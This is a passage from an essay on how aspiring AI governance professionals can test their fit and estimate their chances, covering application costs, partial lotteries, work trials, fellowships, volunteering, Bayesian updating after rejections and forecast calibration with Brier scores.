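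A smaller Australian scheme that limited proposals to 1,200 words offers a more hopeful example. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants spent an average of about 7 days on each proposal. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* takes this as a sign that much of the usual effort is unnecessary. But the grants were typically around AU$70,000, roughly a ninth of the average in the national scheme, and we should expect people to put less work into applying for a smaller grant.

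A time limit is therefore safer than a page limit. Applicants can practise for GovAI's 20-minute reasoning test, for example, but they can't spend a weekend on the test itself.

Employers could also share applications. A commenter on *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice & Job Search* (2025) pointed out that different organisations' tests often measure the same skills, such as prioritisation and judgement under uncertainty, and worried that the strongest candidates might tire of taking so many tests. A shared test would save candidates a lot of time, but someone who had a bad day would fail everywhere. It would also matter more than any single employer's test, so people would prepare harder for it. Employers could reduce both problems by setting a time limit, allowing a second attempt and letting people apply separately.

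Feedback makes the hours applicants spend on unsuccessful applications more useful, though it doesn't reduce them. Seven of the professionals interviewed in 2026 saw better feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities. An employer couldn't realistically write to all 500 applicants, but spending ten minutes on each of the 50 who reach a second stage would take a little over eight hours. At least one organisation has tried a quicker method, sending general comments to everyone it rejected at the same stage.

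The most radical proposal is a partial lottery, in which the employer or funder screens out weak applications and draws the winners at random from the rest. Piper quotes the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who think grant review is already "a lottery without the benefits of being random". A place in the draw is worth less than a guaranteed job or grant, so applicants have less reason to polish their applications. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery that 45 per cent of proposals qualify for is as efficient as funding all of those proposals, no matter how few the lottery funds.

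A lottery could be expensive for a permanent job. If an employer draws one name from the top 20 of 500 applicants, at a validity of 0.4, the person hired will be about 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the top scorer. In the earlier example with normally distributed output, this difference costs the employer about £53,000 over three years, slightly more than all 500 applicants spent. The employer loses nothing if its rankings within the top 20 are meaningless. Fang and Casadevall found that rankings among the best grant proposals nearly were.

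Lotteries suit fellowships better, because fellowships are short and the last few people admitted probably differ little from the first few turned away. A programme could admit its clear favourites and fill the remaining places by lottery among the borderline applicants. It could then learn what the fellowship achieves by comparing the careers of those who won and lost the lottery.

### Applicants who can't afford to wait

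Time spent on applications is a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. A graduate living with their parents can spend a month on work tests. Someone with a full-time job and two children has to do the same tests at night, and someone with no savings may have to turn down paid work to do them.

Contests favour people who give up less by spending time on them. In Tullock's model, if half of the 500 potential applicants give up just 1 per cent more per hour than the others, that half won't apply at all, even if they are equally talented. Real applicants don't respond so sharply, partly because they don't know what their rivals will do, but the effect is in the same direction. A bigger talent pool doesn't help an employer much if people drop out of it for lack of money.

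Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to enter AI safety, made a similar point in a reply to Marais. She wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who would contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving because of family obligations and because they needed an income. Marais agreed, but wondered if some such selection might be appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors. A small nonprofit may well need people who can cope with insecure funding. But savings are a poor measure of that ability, and the argument hardly applies to a government department.

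Applicants also differ in how much time they spend. Among the UK grant applicants, women spent a median of 20 days on a proposal and men 15. The median was 25 days for applicants who weren't white and 15 for white applicants. These gaps remained when Pollitt and colleagues accounted for factors such as experience and grant size. Nobody has collected similar figures for AI governance jobs. In-person work tests that last several days also exclude people who can't get a visa or take time off.

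Three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had won paid fellowships or grants for changing careers, but one person who had made the move successfully called such grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

Employers can compensate applicants for some of their time by paying for work tests, as GovAI does. Paying ten finalists £200 each for an eight-hour test costs £2,000, which is little compared with a year's salary. A fixed fee also gives the employer a reason to keep the test short, whereas an hourly rate would reward applicants for taking longer. Paid tests would not have helped Marais, who spent most of the six months volunteering and looking for work.

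## The case for testing fit first, and how to estimate one's own chances

The middle position is that people should test their fit for AI governance before they or their advisers decide whether they should pursue it. Otherwise, someone can spend hundreds of hours applying for jobs before finding out they dislike reading legislation, which they would have learned from a weekend of reading a bill.

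### Why trials help when nobody can spot talent

An adviser can't tell much about a beginner's talent from one call, and most beginners can't judge it much better themselves. But the adviser can suggest ways to get better evidence without having a view on whether the person is exceptional.

In the earlier example, the best 100 of 1,000 interested people are strong, and a warning that left only the 200 most confident kept 36 of the strong people. Suppose instead that everyone spends about 50 hours on two small trials, and the 200 with the best results look for jobs. If each trial's results have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance and 0.3 with the other trial's results, the combined results have a correlation with later performance of 0.4 × √(2/1.3), or about 0.5. About 51 of the 200 would then be strong. If the best 400 looked for jobs, they would include about 76 of the 100 strong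 people.

This assumes that each trial predicts performance as well as a structured interview does, and a trial that people set for themselves at home may be less accurate. But people who stop after a trial have lost little time. If a job search takes 300 hours, roughly what the German medical graduate spent on 20 applications, 1,000 people would spend 300,000 hours searching. Trials for all 1,000 and searches for only the best 400 would take 170,000 hours.

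The first trials should be easy to pass, because losing a few more evenings after a weekend trial is a smaller mistake than stopping too early and giving up what may be a suitable career. The standard should rise as the next step becomes a bigger commitment, and people should have good evidence before they resign from a job or move to another country.

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends a similar approach to choosing any career. It advises readers to rank their options, identify the uncertainties that could change the ranking, and look for the easiest way to resolve them. The guide mentions a headhunting firm that had placed 20,000 people and found that about 40 per cent of senior hires were gone within 18 months. If employers who know what a job involves choose wrongly that often, a student is unlikely to do better by reflection alone.

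### From a weekend to a fellowship

80,000 Hours arranges its trials as a ladder. It starts with two to five hours of reading and a conversation with someone in the field, moves on to a project of one to four weeks, and ends with commitments of 2 to 24 months. For AI governance, the steps after the first reading might look like this:

| Trial | Cost | What it can show | When to stop or change course |
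|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend memo | About 10 hours | Whether the subject holds someone's interest | They finish and have no wish to read further |
| Course | About 40 hours, sometimes free | Whether they enjoy arguing about policy and can revise their views | They did the reading only out of duty |
| Independent research | About a month | Whether experienced readers find their work useful | Nobody has responded well after a month |
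| Round of applications | 10 to 20 applications | How employers rank them against others | They hardly ever pass the first stage |
| Fellowship | Three months, full-time | How they work under supervision | Their supervisor wouldn't recommend them for similar work |

*Two cheap ways to test your fit for policy work* suggests spending a weekend reading a law that is central to the field and working out what is wrong with it and how to improve it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, runs to more than 100 pages, but its main provisions take up only 20 to 30. Another option, closer to advocacy, is to listen to a parliamentary committee debate and plan the next speech. The post tells beginners not to worry much about quality yet, and to notice which parts they found engaging. Writing up the conclusions as a two-page memo takes little longer and gives someone else something to judge.

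BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* course, for example, has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour small-group discussion. Students can finish it in six days or six weeks. BlueDot says the course is partly for people who want to test their interest, but it gives weaker evidence of research ability than a programme with a research placement. GovAI runs a free evening programme for policy professionals in the US government and think tanks, which takes five hours a week for 12 weeks.

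In 2026, 80,000 Hours advised people doing independent research not to put much more time into working alone if, after about a month, they had received no positive feedback and didn't feel they were making much progress. It added that many researchers need mentors and colleagues, so a fellowship or graduate programme might still suit these people. Someone who learns that they can work only as part of a close team should probably look outside research.

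This is a good rule as long as somebody competent has read the work. A month without responses to a blog nobody reads isn't negative feedback. 80,000 Hours suggests sending the link to people whose judgement the writer respects. The writer also needs to have done a reasonable amount of work, since someone who writes for three hours a week will have done only about 12 hours in a month.

A round of applications is a useful test of fit because employers have seen many people do the job. In a 2023 podcast for 80,000 Hours, Alex Lawsen, who had managed its advisers, said that someone who is rejected at the first stage five times should have a friend check their CV and then keep applying. If they make little progress in any of 20 applications for jobs they had a decent chance of getting, he said, it might be reasonable to stop trying to enter the field for now. He warned that the right cutoff varies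 by field and could be 10, or many more than 20.

Lawsen also said that in a healthy job search, most applications fail at the first stage, and fewer than half of those remaining pass each later stage. Some people tell him they have proof that they'll never make it, but they have just applied for too few jobs. They turn out to have applied for four very competitive ones and come close to an offer in all of them.

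A fellowship gives the best evidence, because an experienced person watches the fellow work. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they choose a project with their supervisor's help. They earn £12,000 for three months in London. Someone with ten years' experience in government may not need most of the earlier steps, but would still benefit from a weekend reading the AI Act.

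### Trials that can fail

Lawsen thinks many people set themselves trials that can't fail. They hold back effort so that, if the result is disappointing, they can tell themselves they might have done brilliantly had they tried harder. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, recognised this from her time as a researcher. She avoided showing people early drafts and delayed publishing so that nobody could say the work was poor. Her research went fairly well, but she never gave anyone much chance to tell her she might be better at something else.

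People can avoid this by deciding in advance what would count as a failure. Lawsen also prefers a concentrated weekend to a couple of hours each week. Hardly anyone knows how much progress to expect from an hour and a half a week, so someone who tests their fit that way may be no closer to a decision after six months.

Asking an experienced reader whether they would forward a memo to a colleague is more useful than asking friends whether it's interesting, because friends will usually say yes.

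80,000 Hours recommends averaging the opinions of at least five experts about one's chances. Suppose each expert's opinion has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, and the experts' opinions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The average of five opinions then has a correlation of about 0.3 with later performance. This is a big improvement on one opinion, but too weak to be anyone's only reason for giving up on a career.

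80,000 Hours also thinks that how fast someone improves, compared with others at the same stage, probably predicts long-term success better than how good they are now. A beginner could gauge their improvement by writing a second memo a month after the first and asking the same reader to compare them.

Trials can also put off people who would have done well. A commenter on *Two cheap ways to test your fit for policy work* worried that readers would struggle with the AI Act and decide they were too stupid for policy, even though such texts take everyone time to understand. Rodriguez pointed out that someone who can't concentrate on a project alone might be fine with a manager. A failed trial is evidence only about jobs that resemble it, so a person who hates writing memos might still be good at running a fellowship.

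### Scarce places, noisy feedback and savings

The main practical objection is that the best trials are also the hardest to get into, so advising people to try a fellowship may just send them into another competition. Applications for the GovAI fellowship that starts in January 2027 closed in July 2026, and candidates could expect a decision in October. The few who got in therefore had to wait six months to begin a three-month trial. Even BlueDot's free governance course is selective, according to 80,000 Hours.

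This is a strong objection to relying on fellowships, but it doesn't apply to early steps such as writing a memo, which nobody needs permission to do. Beginners lack experienced readers, and funders could pay for some. Reading 1,000 memos at half an hour each would take one person 500 hours, or about three months.

Feedback is also noisy, and people who select candidates disagree about how noisy. A manager who had run several hiring rounds at an AI safety organisation thought the process mostly worked, and that candidates rejected without an interview clearly weren't ready and should spend about six months building skills. A research mentor replied that screening CVs is extremely unreliable. The mentor gave applicants a ten-hour task, learned far more from it than from their CVs, and accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper.

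Both were talking mainly about technical research, but the mentor is probably closer to the truth about CVs in governance too, because years of experience predict performance poorly. Applicants should give more weight to feedback on their work than to feedback on their CV.

The third objection is that trials, like applications, favour people with savings, because a fellowship usually means leaving a job. GovAI says it may be able to make accommodations for people who couldn't otherwise afford to join its Washington fellowship, and BlueDot has grants for career transitions, but neither promises to cover everyone who needs help.

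Lawsen suggests that people without a fallback should find one before they attempt anything ambitious. This may mean waiting a year, and some good people will never make the attempt. But encouraging everyone to apply for jobs immediately would use up even more of their savings, and judging them on a single call would save them money only by excluding many of them. The best response is to choose trials that fit around a job for as long as possible.

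### Working instead of applying

In late 2025, *Stop applying and get to work* argued that many people should give up on this kind of competition. Its author had started moving into AI safety that March and had spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The author thought that entry-level positions had become practically impossible for beginners to get, and that repeated applications were teaching people to look competent rather than become competent.

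The post recommends choosing a risk, finding out who is already working to reduce it, and offering those people specific help for free. It is meant for people who expect very powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have a sufficient financial safety net. A commenter agreed that people were spending months on oversubscribed programmes in the hope of gaining experience, when effective volunteering would give them that experience and also do some good.

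Volunteering is a good test of fit because the volunteer does a real task and someone who needs the result sees how well it went. Employers trust this kind of evidence most. One supporter of the post handed a whole project to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while, and thought the volunteer improved it more than the supporter would have.

The case for testing fit first is weaker for policy than for most other work. A critic pointed out that lobbying is hard to start without contacts and credentials, and that people who lobby without knowing what they are doing can cause harm. The author replied that the work could be as modest as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. That is safe, but it is little evidence of whether someone could advise a legislator. A better trial for governance would be to write a short briefing that an organisation has said it needs, and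 have its staff check it before anyone else sees it.

Other critics worried about money. One had seen people feel pressure to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, even when their families depended on them. Several people suggested volunteering a few hours a week alongside a job. Someone else defended applying for jobs because work tests had improved their writing and some organisations had sent useful comments, though applicants have to pass the first round to benefit. One reader proposed linking to the post in rejection letters, but another thought applicants would read the link as a suggestion to do the job for free.

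The post is right that people can contribute before anyone hires them, but it doesn't show how often this leads to a job. Marais volunteered for months and still had no confirmed paid work. If many rejected applicants volunteered, organisations would also have to choose among them and find people to supervise them, which they already struggle to do. A volunteer should therefore set a limit too, for example by agreeing to a project of two to four weeks and then asking whether the organisation would pay for more work. Volunteers can send a few well-chosen applications in the meantime.

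### Starting from a base rate

Applicants who keep going can best start estimating their chances with a reference class, a group of comparable people whose results they know. The choice of group can change the estimate a lot. About 1 in 220 applications for a GovAI fellowship succeed, but if nine in ten are low-effort applications with no chance, the rate for the rest is about 1 in 22. Applicants can use the higher figure if they put in the work, but they should not keep narrowing the group to get a more flattering estimate.

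Suppose someone is considering programmes that accept 3 per cent of applicants, as Pivotal does. Suppose also that strong applicants, meaning those who would do the work well, get offers from 10 per cent of their applications, and others from 1 per cent. For the average to be 3 per cent, two-ninths of applicants must be strong. Before considering any other evidence, this person should therefore put their own chance of being strong at about 22 per cent.

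The next step is to adjust the estimate for evidence that separates strong candidates from weak ones. Good grades and a sincere concern about AI hardly count, because most other applicants have them too. Confidence counts for only a little, because self-ratings are only loosely related to performance. Suppose an experienced editor has praised the applicant's memo and would praise 60 per cent of strong candidates' memos and 40 per cent of the others'. Strong candidates are then 1.5 times as likely as the others to get this praise.

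Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. A chance of two-ninths means odds of 2 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3 to 7, which is a 30 per cent chance of being strong.

Every number in this calculation except the 3 per cent is a guess. Writing the guesses down is still useful, because the applicant can see which ones affect the result most and ask someone in the field about them.

### What ten rejections show

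The manager who had hired for an AI safety organisation passed on a friend's comparison of job hunting to a series of coin flips. Each flip is unlikely to come up heads, but a single head is a big win and lets the person stop flipping for a while. This is a helpful way to think about rejection, because even very good candidates get more rejections than offers. Over ten applications, a strong candidate with a 10 per cent chance each time has a 65 per cent chance of at least one offer, while someone with a 1 per cent chance each time has a 10 per cent chance.

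Applicants don't know whether they are strong candidates, and each rejection makes it a little more likely that they are not. An applicant with a 30 per cent chance of being strong has a 3.7 per cent chance of an offer from the first application. If ten applications were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be 31 per cent. It is actually 26 per cent, because an applicant who is rejected at first is more likely to keep being rejected.

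Suppose that the first ten programmes choose people on their written applications alone, and all ten say no. A strong candidate would get ten rejections in a row 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and anyone else 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). The applicant's chance of being strong is now

(0.3 × 0.35) / (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 14 per cent.

Ten rejections have roughly halved the estimate, which is a good reason to think again but not proof of anything.

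On the eleventh application, the applicant reaches the final round. If strong candidates reach final rounds 40 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent, this multiplies the odds that the applicant is strong by eight, raising the estimated probability from 14 to about 57 per cent. One final round outweighs ten rejections because almost everybody gets rejections, but few weak candidates reach a final round. If the employer then hires somebody else, the estimate falls only to about 55 per cent.

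The stage of each rejection therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the first ten programmes had also held final rounds with the same odds, and the applicant had reached none of them. A strong candidate would miss all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time, so the estimate would have fallen from 30 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent. Reaching a final round on the eleventh attempt would then raise it only to about 3 per cent.

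### Why similar employers' rejections overlap

That last result is too harsh, because the calculation treats the ten rejections as independent. They wouldn't be independent if the applicant had sent ten think tanks the same CV and writing sample. If one think tank rejects a civil servant because it can't tell what their job titles mean, the other nine will probably do the same, so the civil servant learns little more from ten rejections than from one.

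If the ten programmes that choose on written applications alone can't interpret the CVs of half of strong candidates, those candidates never get an offer. If the other half get offers 20 per cent of the time, the average for strong candidates is still 10 per cent. The chance that a strong candidate gets ten rejections then rises from 35 to 55 per cent, and the applicant's estimate falls from 30 to 21 per cent, rather than to 14 per cent.

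In the same example, if the applicant is strong after all, there is now a 90 per cent chance that the CV is the problem. They should ask someone in the field to read it, or apply to a different kind of employer, such as a government agency that recognises the job titles. They would learn very little from an eleventh application to another think tank with the same CV.

Praise can also overlap as evidence. Five friends who like the applicant and have read the same memo don't provide five independent opinions of it.

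### Keeping score

People remember their good predictions better than their bad ones. *Personal predictions for decisions seeking insights* gives an example from its author, who interviewed a job applicant and emailed a supervisor with doubts. The employer hired the applicant anyway. A few years later the applicant was doing an excellent job, and the author was surprised to find the email, having completely forgotten it. The author could think of hardly any good predictions they had forgotten.

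Applicants can avoid this by writing down a probability before they know the result. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

For example, an applicant estimates an 80 per cent chance of finishing a memo by Sunday, a 60 per cent chance of getting a reply from a reader within a week, and a 30 per cent chance of passing the first stage of an application. They finish the memo, hear nothing from the reader and pass the first stage. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.49, so the Brier score, which is their average, is about 0.30. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent every time, but three forecasts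 are far too few to show whether the applicant is badly calibrated.

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects to score 0.21 by writing 70 per cent and 0.30 by writing 100 per cent.

But scores for rare events can be misleading. An applicant who has a 3 per cent chance at every programme and always forecasts 0 will score about 0.03 on average, which looks excellent but is slightly worse than the score of about 0.029 they would get by always forecasting 3 per cent. So applicants should compare their score with what they would have got by forecasting the base rate every time. Job offers are also too rare for anyone to learn much about their calibration from them within a year.

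Forecasting more frequent events is better practice. *One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration* recommends making weekly forecasts about which planned tasks one will finish. Five forecasts a week produce about 65 results in three months and help people plan how long a trial will take. But someone who accurately predicts which chores they will finish may still misjudge their memos. *Personal predictions for decisions seeking insights* suggests looking at each category of prediction separately, so an applicant should also forecast how readers and employers will respond.

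Nobody should expect a score close to zero. One organisation scored 743 forecasts about its own work and got 0.217. It was reasonably well calibrated overall but overconfident when it was at least 90 per cent sure.

Someone can also be well calibrated without knowing which applications are most likely to succeed. If 3 per cent of their applications succeed, a person who gives every programme a 3 per cent chance is well calibrated, but their estimates don't help them choose where to apply. A researcher who recommends calibration practice guessed that most people in effective altruism could become almost perfectly calibrated on numerical trivia in about two hours, but that this would improve their research by at most 1 per cent. It is therefore worth spending two hours on this practice, but probably not a month.

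### How likely success has to be

Two people with the same chance of success can reasonably make different decisions. Suppose that a person loses *C* by trying, whatever happens, and a further *L* if they fail, and that success is worth *G* more than their next-best option. Trying is worthwhile if their chance of success is higher than (*C* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

The gain can include the value that the person puts on their counterfactual impact.

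| Situation | Cost of trying | Additional loss from failing | Gain from succeeding | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching in the evenings while employed | £3,000 | £0 | £150,000 | 2% |
| Six months without pay, with savings | £15,000 | £0 | £150,000 | 10% |
| Six months without pay, with no savings | £15,000 | £30,000 | £150,000 | 25% |
| Six months without pay, with savings and a good alternative | £15,000 | £0 | £30,000 | 50% |

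Failure hurts people with no savings more, because they have to borrow at high rates and take the first job that comes along. People who already have work that is nearly as valuable have less to gain from success.

Suppose the applicant from the earlier example can make ten applications in six months. Their initial 26 per cent chance of at least one offer is high enough in every situation except the last, though only just high enough for someone without savings. After ten independent rejections, the chance of an offer from another ten applications falls to about 17 per cent. At that point, someone with savings could reasonably go on for another six months, but someone without them should take a paid job and can keep applying in the evenings.
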